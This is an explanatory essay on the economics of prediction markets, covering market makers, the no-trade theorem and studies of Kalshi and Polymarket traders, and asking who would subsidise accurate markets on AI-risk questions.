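# Who pays for prediction markets on AI risk when there are no uninformed traders

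## How a prediction market works and where its profits come from

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Because the payout is fixed, people can read the price as a probability. On October 16, 2004, a contract paying $1 if John Kerry beat George W. Bush in that year's US presidential election cost 39 cents, which put Kerry's chances at about 39 percent. *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006) takes that price from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which academics at the University of Iowa's business school started in the late 1980s to teach students about trading. In the four elections before Hahn and Tetlock wrote, prices there were closer to the result than the polls more than 75 percent of the time.

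Prediction markets have since become a large business, led by Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. The two exchanges' combined monthly volume was $0.8 billion in July 2024. It reached $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026, according to *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), and sport accounts for most of the increase between those two months.

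Prediction markets appeal to people trying to foresee harm from AI because they produce public probabilities backed by money. But a price carries information only if informed people trade on what they know, and they want to be paid for doing so.

### One contract, from listing to payout

Suppose an exchange lists the contract "Will a US federal law requiring government approval of advanced AI models take effect by December 31, 2027?" To prevent disputes, the exchange has to write rules that define "approval" and "advanced" and name the official source that decides the outcome. Traders set the price, not the exchange. According to Polymarket's documentation, the first price appears when one person offers, say, 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. Because the two offers add up to $1, the exchange matches them and turns the dollar into one Yes share and one No share.

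Both sides of a trade on Kalshi pay in full up front, and the exchange keeps their stakes in separate accounts until the question settles, so nobody can lose more than they put down and no loser can fail to pay (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026, *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*). According to Kalshi's help page *Who are you trading with?*, members always trade with other members, never with the exchange.

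Either holder can sell before 2027. If the price of Yes rises to 70 cents next month, the first buyer can sell the share for a 10-cent profit. If the law takes effect in time, whoever then holds the Yes share collects $1 and the No share is worthless. Otherwise, the No holder collects the $1.

A trader who believes the law has probability *q* expects a Yes share to pay *q* dollars on average, so buying one at price *p* brings an expected profit of *q* − *p*. At 60 cents, someone who believes the probability is 70 percent expects to make 10 cents on each Yes share. Someone who believes it is 45 percent prefers No, which costs 40 cents and is worth 55 cents to them. Yes buyers push the price up and No buyers push it down until the money on the two sides balances. Reading 60 cents as 60 percent also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their average gain and don't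 mind the swings around it.

Even then the price need not equal what traders believe on average. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, models a market of risk-neutral traders who each stake a fixed budget on whichever side looks cheap to them. At 75 cents, a Yes share costs three times as much as a No share, so three quarters of the money must be on the Yes side for the shares to pair up. Because the model assumes budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders must be on that side too. An observer can therefore infer from the price how many traders hold a belief above it, but not how far above. The average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², which at 75 cents means from about 56 to 94 percent. This range narrows as the price approaches 0 or 1, so Manski treats prices near those ends as very informative about average belief.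 For rare disasters, though, even a narrow range can cover very different levels of risk. At 5 cents the average could be 0.25 percent or nearly 10 percent, an almost forty-fold difference. If richer traders tend to favor one side, the price also shifts toward their beliefs.

### The order book and the market maker

After the first match, people trade through an order book, the list of all offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* gives an example in which some members are bidding 71 cents for 75,000 Yes contracts and others are offering 5,010 at 74 cents. The same list also gives the prices for No, since an offer to buy Yes at 71 cents amounts to an offer to sell No at 29 cents.

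The spread is the gap between the lowest price at which a trader can buy and the highest price at which a trader can sell, here 3 cents. A trader who buys at 74 cents and sells right away gets only 71. Anyone who wants 10,000 contracts can buy 5,010 at 74 cents and must pay more for the rest. Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price far, and a market with little of it is called thin.

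In a thin market, traders can't count on getting the displayed price. Polymarket displays the midpoint of the spread, so a best bid of 34 cents and a best ask of 40 appear as 37 percent. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site displays the last trade instead, however old it is. Reddy's *How Prediction Markets Handle Liquidity, Noise, and Manipulation* gives an example of a misleading price. A lone seller asks £0.60, then someone else posts £0.40, and the probability seems to have fallen from 60 to 40 percent, though only two small orders have been placed.

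Market makers, people or programs that stand ready both to buy and to sell, keep books from getting that thin. A market maker who bids 48 cents and asks 52 hopes to buy from one trader, sell to another, and keep the 4-cent spread. Kalshi describes its makers as mostly individuals and small institutions, but it also formally signs up firms. Its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, in force from March 2024, required participants to post quotes in designated contracts during set hours. The program aimed to tighten spreads, and such firms get lower fees and adjusted position limits in return.

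Many makers never complete the round trip. Bartlett and O'Hara found in Polymarket's public trading record that makers held 92 percent of their positions to the end in markets on a single event. Their business therefore looks more like writing insurance than running a shop, and it exposes them to adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts an offer does so because they know something the maker does not. A maker who sells to or buys from a better-informed trader and holds the contract loses the full distance from the trade price to $0 or $1, while a stock dealer in the same position typically loses a few cents as the price drifts.

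### Whose money the winners collect

Suppose the maker quoting 48 and 52 cents on the AI law trades with two customers. The first is a noise trader, someone who trades for a reason other than information, such as fun, loyalty or error, and who on average loses to people who have information. This customer has a hunch about Congress and buys 100 Yes shares at 52 cents. The second is an informed trader, someone who trades because they have information or analysis that the price does not yet reflect. This customer has spent weeks talking to congressional staff, has concluded that the bill will not pass, and buys 100 No shares, also at 52 cents (the maker's 48-cent bid for Yes is equivalent to an offer to sell No at 52 cents).

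| | Position | Profit if there is no law | Profit if there is a law | Profit if there is no law, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise trader | 100 Yes at 52¢ | −$52 | +$48 | −$53 |
| Informed trader | 100 No at 52¢ | +$48 | −$52 | +$47 |
| Market maker | Other side of both | +$4 | +$4 | +$4 |
| All traders together | | $0 | $0 | −$2 |

Traders' gains and losses add up to zero whatever Congress does, because traders pay $1 for each pair of shares and the pair pays out $1. Reselling doesn't change this, since any extra money the seller gets comes from the buyer. Stock markets differ because companies pay dividends from money they earn outside the market.

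Fees then make the total negative. The last column uses the formula in Polymarket's *Fees*: the number of shares × a rate × *p* × (1 − *p*). The rate is 0.04 for politics and technology, so the fee on 100 shares near 50 cents is about $1, and only the person who accepts a posted offer pays it. Polymarket returns a quarter of those fees to makers, the traders who post offers, which would reduce the traders' joint loss here from $2 to $1.50. It charges no fees on geopolitical questions. Kalshi's *Fees* describes a charge on a contract's expected earnings, with an extra charge on makers in some markets.

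Every dollar an informed trader earns comes either from another trader's loss or from someone outside the trading. A subsidy is money that someone puts into a market expecting to lose it, in return for a better price or more trading. Whoever pays it is the sponsor.

Take the noise trader out of the example and the difficulty appears. The maker buys 100 Yes shares at 48 cents from the informed trader, finds nobody to sell them to, and loses $48 when the bill dies. Bartlett and O'Hara write the maker's break-even condition as

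*s* + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

where *s* is what the maker earns from the spread on an average contract, α is the share of trading that comes from informed traders, σ is the maker's average gain on each contract with everyone else, and ℓ is the loss on each contract with an informed trader. Put in some invented numbers. If one contract in five goes to an informed trader and costs the maker 48 cents, the maker needs 12 cents from each of the other four, leaving the spread aside. If every contract goes to an informed trader, the σ term vanishes, and only a spread as large as the loss itself would keep the maker in business. At that price hardly anyone would trade.

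In a chapter of the volume that Hahn and Tetlock edited, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz model why people make bets that lose money on average. In their model, a trader acts as if the probability were the true probability plus an error plus the bet's entertainment value. If the true probability is 30 percent, a fan who overestimates it by 5 points and gets 3 cents' worth of enjoyment from the bet will pay up to 38 cents for a share worth 30. Hedging adds another term, since someone whose job would suffer under a new law may knowingly overpay for Yes shares as insurance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought prediction markets were too small for much hedging, though Kalshi now counts hedgers among its main types of member.

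Traders aren't labeled as informed or uninformed, and many who lose money think they are informed. Bartlett and O'Hara suggest telling them apart by their behavior, because informed traders all take the same side and keep buying until the price is right, while the others can take either side.

In one of their cases, both groups traded in the same market. In the week before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi members traded 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity brothers bought No. The Yes price fell from roughly 70 cents to 30, and the contract settled at No. People accepting posted offers had bought 518,000 Yes contracts at an average of 19 cents, so they lost about $98,000. The makers on the other side finished $29,274 ahead, which implies that roughly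 $69,000 went to the people who had bought No, including those who knew the family's plans.

### Questions about AI risk

Questions about AI risk here cover catastrophes, such as whether an AI system will cause more than a thousand deaths in one event before 2030, and smaller incidents, such as whether a developer will admit that a model copied itself to outside computers without permission. They also cover dangerous capabilities, such as whether a government institute will report that a model gives novices real help toward a biological weapon. Laws are included because they change the odds of the rest, and so are milestones, such as the date by which AI systems do most of a leading laboratory's research.

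Few questions about AI risk look like fun to bet on. Pew Research Center (2026) found that sport has made up 80 percent of the volume on Kalshi and 39 percent on Polymarket since July 2024. Cryptocurrency accounted for 7 and 20 percent, and politics for 4 and 32 percent, which leaves 9 percent on each exchange for everything else. The study also found that the median Polymarket trader placed about three quarters of their trades on a single topic.

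Wolfers and Zitzewitz had seen the same pattern two decades earlier on TradeSports, an exchange that attracted traders with contracts on elections, *American Idol* and the fate of Martha Stewart. Volume and liquidity fell fast as contracts became more "wonkish", and a contract on whether there would be a Palestinian state by 2005 did poorly. Today, a contract on a contest between two famous chatbots might attract fans, but one on the findings of a government test of biological-weapons capability probably would not, and the people most likely to trade it are those who have studied the subject.

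Without noise traders, informed traders would trade only with one another. Under the no-trade theorem, rational traders who start from the same beliefs and have no other reason to trade will not bet on private information. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Reddy quotes, regards noise traders as a free subsidy to a market. A market that fails to attract them can still offer to pay for information directly, so for AI risk someone would have to decide that the forecast is worth paying for.

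## Why fully informed traders stop trading

Halfway through the growing season, a grain trader gets a private report on the crop. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) argued in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that the trader should not bet on the report in the futures market if the other traders are rational too. Anyone willing to take the other side probably has a reason, and once the trader accounts for that reason, the bet no longer looks good. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. Most economists call it the no-trade theorem.

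The theorem has three main conditions:

- Before the private information arrives, the traders have no gains from trade left. People who wanted insurance have bought it, and people who wanted to bet on a difference of opinion have already done so.
- The traders agree on how to read evidence. A shared prior, meaning the same starting probabilities for everything, guarantees this. Milgrom and Stokey need only a weaker condition, which they call concordant beliefs. Two traders can start at 20 and 60 percent on some event, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were coming and how likely if it were not.
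- It is common knowledge that everyone involved wants the trade. Each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In practice this requires common knowledge that everyone is rational.

Milgrom and Stokey also assume that nobody likes risk for its own sake. Under these conditions, however the market is designed, private information can at most leave traders indifferent to a trade, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all.

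The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that after the private reports arrive, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts some trade, and at least one trader strictly gains from it. Then there is a set of circumstances that every trader can recognize and in which they all accept. Before the reports arrived, they could have agreed to make the trade if those circumstances arose. That agreement would have helped someone and hurt nobody, but the first condition rules out any such agreement.

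### Two traders and one contract

Traders A and B can trade a contract on whether a federal law will require approval of advanced AI models. Both start at 50 percent, and each knows the other does. Each then hears news about the bill from a separate source that is right 70 percent of the time. A's news is good for the bill, so A now believes 70 percent and offers to buy Yes shares at 60 cents, expecting to make 10 cents on each.

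B sees the offer and infers that A had good news. If B's news was also good, the two signals put the probability at 84 percent (odds of 0.7 × 0.7 to 0.3 × 0.3, or 49 to 9). If B's news was bad, the signals cancel and the probability returns to 50 percent.

| B's news | How often, given A's good news | Value of a Yes share | B's response at 60¢ | A's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 58% | 84¢ | Refuses to sell | No trade |
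| Bad | 42% | 50¢ | Sells | −10¢ |

A gets the shares only when they are worth 50 cents, so A should not have offered 60. No other price would benefit both traders either. Above 50 cents, A loses money. Below 50 cents, B won't sell, because a share is worth at least 50 cents to anyone who has drawn the right conclusion from A's offer. At exactly 50 cents neither side gains, so a small fee is enough to stop the trade.

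A trade happens only if someone skips a step in their reasoning. If B ignores what the offer reveals and considers only the bad news, B will value a Yes share at 30 cents and gladly sell at 45. A then makes 5 cents a share on average.

When A doesn't trade, the price doesn't reflect A's information. If A has good news, B has it too more than half the time. Someone who could see both signals would then put the probability at 84 percent, but the last price is still 50 cents. Milgrom and Stokey prove that the price can in principle move to 84 cents without any trades, but someone has to post the offers that move it, and whoever does so reveals information and earns nothing for it.

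Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which trade stops only if traders fully reason through what the other side would do. Two traders with partly overlapping information consider a bet at even money, and each privately believes that their own side has a two-thirds chance of winning. Naive traders both accept. Traders who also ask whether the other would accept still take the bet, because the answer is yes in every case they consider possible, so they learn nothing from it. Traders who reason all the way through notice that in one extreme case the other side knows enough to refuse. They should therefore refuse in the neighboring case, which changes the right choice in the case after that, and so on. They conclude that the bet goes through only when the odds really are even, so they can't expect to gain from it.

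Few traders reason through the whole chain of what each knows about what the others know. Lecture slides by the economist Stephen Morris, *Trade and Information* (2009), cover the case where common knowledge is only approximate. If traders are nearly certain of one another's willingness to trade at every step of the chain, trade nearly vanishes. If they are sure for only the first several steps, the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

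### Why some mispricing has to remain

Milgrom and Stokey ended by asking why anyone bothers to gather information that brings no profit, a question they called disturbing. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, had approached the same problem through the cost of research. If the price revealed everything traders had found out, people who did no research could learn the findings from the price for free, and those who paid for research would never earn the money back. They would stop paying, and the price would no longer reveal anything. But once nobody does research, the first person to start again can make a good profit, so neither situation lasts.

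Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must stay partly wrong, in what they called an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is something a trader can discover by paying a cost *c*, and nobody can foresee the rest. The amount of the asset for sale also varies at random. This is the noise in the model, and because of it an uninformed trader who sees a high price can't tell whether others have good news or the asset is just scarce. People switch between doing research and not doing it until both choices leave them equally well off. At that point

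1 − ρ² = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where ρ² measures how much of the research findings an observer can recover from the price (0 is nothing, 1 is everything), *a* is how much traders dislike risk, and *n* compares the uncertainty that research can remove with the uncertainty that it can't. If research removes half of the uncertainty, *n* is 1. Let *a* × *c* be 0.1, and the price reveals about 78 percent of the findings. Doubling the cost brings that down to 51 percent. When *a* × *c* reaches about 0.35, nobody does research and the price reveals nothing.

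The formula does not include the amount of noise because, in this model, changes in research exactly offset it. Extra noise makes the price harder to read, which makes research more profitable, so more people do it and restore the information that the noise removed. But the market still needs some noise, because the number of researchers and the amount of trade shrink toward zero as noise does. Since running a market costs money, it will close before noise reaches zero.

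Markets in this model are also thin when research is so expensive that nobody does it or so cheap that everybody does. In both cases traders have the same beliefs and little to trade about. AI could bring about the second case by making research nearly free. Grossman and Stiglitz add that opening a new market can remove the disagreement that made people want it, because its price gives everyone another clue to what the informed traders know.

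### How informed customers widen the spread

A market maker has to post prices before knowing who will respond. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives those prices for a market maker who has no costs, is indifferent to risk, has unlimited cash and shares, and earns zero expected profit because of competition. There is still a spread, because the ask has to equal the contract's expected value given that somebody has just chosen to buy it, and the bid has to equal its expected value given that somebody has just chosen to sell it.

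Suppose a contract starts at 50 cents, 20 percent of customers know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The next customer is then a buyer with probability 0.6 if the answer is Yes and 0.4 if it is No, so a purchase raises the probability of Yes from 50 to 60 percent. The market maker has to ask 60 cents and, by the same reasoning, bid 40.

| Share of informed customers | Bid and ask if they know the outcome | Bid and ask if their information is right 70% of the time |
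|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5¢ and 52.5¢ | 49¢ and 51¢ |
| 20% | 40¢ and 60¢ | 46¢ and 54¢ |
| 50% | 25¢ and 75¢ | 40¢ and 60¢ |
| 100% | 0¢ and $1 | 30¢ and 70¢ |

In the bottom row, every customer is informed and nobody gains by trading. For example, an informed customer who estimates the probability at 70 percent has to pay 70 cents for the contract.

Uninformed customers leave as the spread widens, which the table doesn't account for. Suppose 100 people visit a market and 20 of them know the outcome. The market maker quotes 40 and 60 cents, and half of the other 80 decide that paying 10 cents more than the fair price is too much for entertainment. Now 20 of the 60 remaining customers are informed, so the maker has to quote about 33 and 67. Half of the 40 uninformed customers then leave, which raises the informed share to 50 percent and moves the quotes to 25 and 75. Before long, only informed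 customers are left.

Glosten and Milgrom show that a market can shut down when informed traders are too numerous, or know too much, relative to the number of other traders willing to accept the spread. A closed market tends to stay closed because trading would have revealed what the informed traders know. It reopens when they leave or when the news becomes public some other way. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could be better off if the market maker could lose money on some trades and recover it on others. If trading continues, the spread tends to narrow as trades reveal what the informed traders know.

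Bartlett and O'Hara did a similar calculation for makers in prediction markets, who mostly hold their contracts until the market resolves. If 20 percent of buyers are informed, a maker selling at around 50 cents must charge 10 cents above the midpoint to break even, the same as in the table. In their Kalshi data, makers charged an average of about 3 cents above the midpoint, which is enough to break even only if at most 6 percent of buyers are informed. Makers in those markets still made money overall because the people accepting their offers overpaid for Yes.

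That cushion doesn't always protect market makers. In January 2026 Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call. The company's co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the Yes price jumped. Some traders had read the rules, which required the exact phrase. Over the next 40 minutes buyers took 210,000 No contracts and 71,000 Yes contracts, and the Yes price fell from about 90 cents to below 40. The makers lost $85,407 during the interview. Traders could profit without inside information by reading the contract more closely than the makers had.

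Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, looked at the problem from the informed trader's side. In his model one insider knows what an asset is worth and places an order at the same time as noise traders, who order at random. Market makers see only the total and set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total. The random orders hide the insider's, but only up to a point, since a bigger order pushes the price further against the insider. The insider therefore holds back. After one round of trading, the price has absorbed half of what the insider knows, however much noise trading there is. The insider's expected profit works out as

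½ × σ(value) × σ(noise)

where σ(value) is the typical distance between the starting price and what the insider knows the asset to be worth, and σ(noise) is the typical size of the noise traders' net order. Doubling the noise trading doubles the insider's profit.

The formula gives a rough estimate of what a trader would earn by researching the AI law. It is rough because Kyle assumes that values follow a bell curve, while the contract pays $0 or $1. Suppose a few weeks of research typically shifts a careful trader's estimate by 20 cents. If noise traders' orders typically leave a net imbalance of 10,000 contracts, the trader earns about $1,000. If the imbalance is 500 contracts, the trader earns about $50, which is too little to justify weeks of work. Kyle's insider gets the information for free, so noise affects only the size of the profit. When traders have to pay for information, as in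 Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the amount of noise can determine whether anyone does the research.

### Which conditions fail for AI risk

People who disagree about AI risk almost certainly don't share a prior. Morris describes a result by the economist Yossi Feinberg that people with a shared prior can never have common knowledge that they disagree. Some researchers have read one another's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, argued about them in public for years and kept their own numbers, which is about as close to common knowledge of disagreement as people get.

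Two such people can bet and both expect to profit. If one puts the probability at 5 percent and the other at 40 percent, then at a price of 20 cents for a Yes share, the first expects to gain 15 cents on each No share and the second 20 cents on each Yes share. Neither has to worry much about why the other is willing to bet, because each has heard the other's reasons. The same offer in an anonymous order book would be more suspicious.

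But two traders with different priors tend to make such a bet only once. After they have staked as much as they want to, no gains from trade remain, and the theorem's first condition holds again. If they also agree on how to read new evidence, private information gives them no reason to trade further, even though their probabilities are still far apart.

Steady trading requires people to disagree about what the evidence means, and on AI risk they often do. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of some catastrophe at 20 percent, and then a laboratory reports that a model evaded its monitors in a test. One thinks this result is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and raises the estimate to 43 percent. The other thinks artificial tests are equally likely to produce such a result either way, and stays at 20. They can now bet against each other, though both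 have read the same public report.

Overconfidence works in a similar way. In an example from Morris's slides, Alice sees a signal about a fifty-fifty question and believes it is right three quarters of the time, while Bob thinks it is right two thirds of the time. They agree that Bob will pay Alice $24 if her prediction is correct and that she will pay him $60 if it is wrong. Alice expects to gain $3 on average, and Bob expects to gain $4. If the signal is actually right 70 percent of the time, Alice loses an average of $1.20 per bet. Experts on AI are probably no less prone to overconfidence than other experts, and because many AI questions take years to settle, an overconfident trader may not find out for a long time.

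Whether traders have a reason to hedge depends on the question. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) models a trader with wealth *w* who stands to lose *H* if an event happens. This trader acts as if the event's probability *p* were higher by *H* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*. Someone with $200,000 who would lose $40,000 under the AI law would pay up to 5 cents extra for a Yes share near 50 cents. AI companies' employees and investors could have this reason to trade. A contract on a catastrophe is poor insurance because the buyer may not be alive to collect, or the money may no longer buy much.

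Enjoyment is the weakest motive for trading here because few AI-risk contracts are fun to hold, though some people will stake small sums to have their correct predictions on record. Money from an outside sponsor would do more to encourage trading, because all the informed traders could then expect to gain at once.

### Informed people who do bet against each other

Professionals trade with other professionals in many markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe one that closely resembled a prediction market, Economic Derivatives, which Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs started in 2002 to let traders bet on economic statistics before their release. All its customers were institutions, and its volume reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The traders reportedly used it for hedging, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz suspected that professional pride also played a part, since analysts don't like to admit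 that they know only as much as their average colleague.

*Why prediction markets aren't popular*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Works in Progress, considers the same objection for options, foreign exchange and insurance, where every gain is someone else's loss and sophisticated traders deal with each other. It argues that somebody in each of these markets has a reason to trade other than information. Companies that earn money abroad need to protect themselves against exchange rate changes. Many options traders are gambling, and the median S&P 500 option expires the same day.

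This explains much of the trading but probably not all of it. Morris concludes that people trade far more in financial markets than hedging and similar motives can explain, so some of them must be betting on beliefs that they know others reject. A theory in which informed people never bet against each other is therefore wrong about actual markets.

The theorem is still a good guide because trading tends to shrink as uninformed traders leave a market. The *Works in Progress* essay treats the complete absence of trade as an unrealistic limit and compares a market of experts to a poker table where every other player is a champion. Some people will still play, but they will play fewer hands for smaller stakes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that the same market may be able to settle at either a high or a low level of trading. A fixed group of insiders in effect taxes everyone else, so each trade costs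 less when more people share the tax. A busy market therefore stays cheap to trade in, while a quiet one stays expensive, which keeps new traders away.

Markets on AI risk start with little trading, and on some questions a few people know far more than everyone else. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer admits that one of its models copied itself to outside computers, and the best outside estimate of that is 5 percent. If half the customers work for the developer and know the answer, Glosten and Milgrom's rule gives a bid of 1.7 cents and an ask of 13.6 cents. People can still trade at those prices, and a few with strong opinions might. But anyone using that market for a forecast would learn only that the risk is between about 1 in 60 and 1 in 7.

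## Who pays for accurate prices today

Most people who trade on the large exchanges lose money, and their losses pay the few traders who make prices accurate. This is easiest to see on Polymarket, because its blockchain makes every trade and the account behind it public.

The 2026 working paper *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, by Roberto Gómez-Cram of London Business School and three co-authors, covers 1.72 million accounts that traded $13.76 billion on 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Among that many accounts, some will make large profits by luck, so the researchers compared each account's results with 10,000 simulations that chose the side of each bet at random. Only 12 percent of the biggest winners beat this benchmark. About 60 percent of the winners who seemed to have been lucky lost money on a separate set of events.

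According to Gómez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the majority of traders generate most of the volume without improving accuracy, and "their losses fund the informed minority". LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* found that skilled traders made up 3.1 percent of accounts and market makers 0.1 percent, while 67 percent of accounts lost money through bad luck or lack of skill. When skilled traders and market makers bought, the price tended to rise afterward and the event was more likely to happen. Prices were also closer to the eventual result when these accounts did more of the trading. Of the accounts that qualified as skilled in one sample, 44 percent qualified again in another, compared with about 10 percent in a similar test of mutual funds.

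Losing bettors provide a lot of money for accurate prices, but much of it is wasted. Skilled traders and market makers made more than 30 percent of all profits, so as much as two thirds may have gone to other accounts, many of them apparently lucky. Some winners were probably insiders, who didn't need to do any research. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that the researchers flagged 1,950 suspected insider accounts from patterns in how people opened and used them.

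### Kalshi's election traders

Kalshi doesn't publish its customers' records, but it gave anonymized ones to Crane and Strumpf (2026) for *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. The records cover Kalshi's election markets from October 4, 2024, when it could first list them, to election day, and include $338 million of purchases. Crane and Strumpf grouped users by number of trades.

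| Trades made | Share of users | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded, after fees | Share of presidential bets on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 27% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 56% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 59% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 68% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 64% |

Only the most active group of traders made money. The other four groups together lost roughly 90 cents for every $100 traded on these markets, and people who made 11 to 100 trades accounted for nearly half of that loss. People who traded once lost the most per dollar, but they staked too little to account for much of the total.

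Those one-time traders put 73 percent of their presidential bets on Kamala Harris. Crane and Strumpf suggest that they were either betting on the candidate they supported or attracted by the bigger payout on the less likely winner, and both are noise traders' motives. Among people who made more than 100 trades, the politics of their home zip code was unrelated to which side they took.

Crane and Strumpf measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. On the presidency, Kalshi scored 0.185 over the last month, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. One election can't show much, since any forecaster who gave Donald Trump better odds would have scored better. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House of Representatives races are more revealing. They drew $236,000 in total, against $168 million for its two main presidential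 contracts. On the House races, Kalshi scored 0.241 and the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192. Someone who bet on the model's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents per dollar staked. Crane and Strumpf warn that these contracts traded for only six days, so Kalshi may just have had a bad week, but in theory, prices should be poor where there is little money to win.

Losing bettors aren't enough to make prices accurate if informed traders can't bet much against them. PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the 2024 presidential race, worse than every market without such a cap. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58 percent of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36 percent of theirs on him. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap stops profit-seeking traders from betting enough to set the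 price.

### What the bots are paid for

*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, Bloomberg News) covers every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. More than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had gained that much. The reporters counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active, or made 1,000 in total. Bots gained $131 million, and all other accounts together lost the same amount. Most bots lost money, and most of the gain went to 823 accounts that made over $100,000 each.

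Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, defined which traders counted as bots and concluded from 222 million trades that bots don't win by forecasting better. Ordinary traders picked the right side 51.3 percent of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9 percent of the time and earned $133 million, according to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*. The difference was the price they paid. Someone who buys at 50 cents and is right 55 percent of the time makes 5 cents a share on average. Someone who waits for the news and buys at 85 cents has to be right 85 percent of the time to break even. On average, bots bought more than eight days before a market resolved, and casual traders about three. This timing explained about 70 percent of the bots' advantage, and the rest came from placing orders well and earning the spread instead of paying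 it.

This does not quite show that bots lack information. The share of correct picks ignores the odds, so a person who buys only 95-cent favorites will nearly always be right without knowing anything special. Informed traders also buy early, before the price moves their way. Gómez-Cram's group compared results with random betting and found that some accounts do know more. The two studies are compatible if many bots earn money by quoting prices quickly and a smaller number of accounts, some of them bots, earn it by being right.

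The difference between quoting prices and doing research matters to anyone hoping that losing bettors will pay for forecasts on AI risk. A program that quotes prices quickly makes trading cheaper, but it doesn't do weeks of research into whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Informed traders need someone to trade with, and market makers fill that role. In 41.6 million Kalshi trades that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, makers of contracts about a particular company or person won 63.4 percent of the time. They earned about 16 cents on each contract they won and lost about 23 cents on each one they didn't, for an average profit of 1.9 cents. On contracts about the economy or asset prices, where insiders are rarer, makers earned an average of only 0.8 cents. The public overpaid for Yes by more in markets on companies and people, which kept market making profitable where makers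 were most likely to lose money to insiders.

Each bettor's contribution is usually small. For six weeks in May and June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed 11,989 accounts that had traded on popular events. The typical account made 46 trades, spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. Nine percent lost more than $1,000, and 7 percent gained that much. Among accounts with at least 1,000 trades, the typical one lost about $140, and more accounts lost over $1,000 than gained that much. On Kalshi the most active group made money on average, but that group could still include many traders who lost money.

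### Savers, gamblers and sharps

In a 2024 Works in Progress essay, Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish sort traders into savers, gamblers and sharps. Savers want to build wealth, so they buy stocks and bonds whether or not they have any insight into prices, which gives professionals plenty of people to trade with. Savers have no reason to buy prediction contracts, which on average return less than they cost.

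Gamblers want excitement and quick results. Whitaker and Mazlish found that in late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a single match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples, where no player ranked higher than 87th in the world. Betting on elections increases near the end for the same reason, and the last five days of the 2024 campaign accounted for 63 percent of the volume in Kalshi's election markets.

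Sharps are people who trade to profit from better analysis. They prefer large markets, since a 1 percent edge in a billion-dollar market is worth more than a 10 percent edge in a $50 million one. If a sharp thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents, but $100 of buying is enough to move the price to 60, the analysis earns only a few dollars. Niche questions bore gamblers and offer savers nothing, so only sharps are left, and they would rather not trade against each other. Whitaker and Mazlish thought that a subsidy could replace the missing gamblers, but doubted that many people would pay one.

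They expected prediction markets to stay small even if regulators lifted every restriction. At the time, only ten contracts on Kalshi had more than $100,000 in volume. The forecast was wrong. Polymarket's active accounts grew from about 1,600 in December 2023 to more than 519,000 two years later, and the two big exchanges now handle tens of billions of dollars a month.

Their account of what gamblers like has held up better. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) sorts by subject $23.67 billion of Polymarket purchases made between November 2022 and March 2026.

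| Subject | Amount paid | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | $8.72 billion | 36.8% |
| Politics | $6.74 billion | 28.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | $5.97 billion | 25.2% |
| Culture | $1.01 billion | 4.3% |
| Finance | $0.81 billion | 3.4% |
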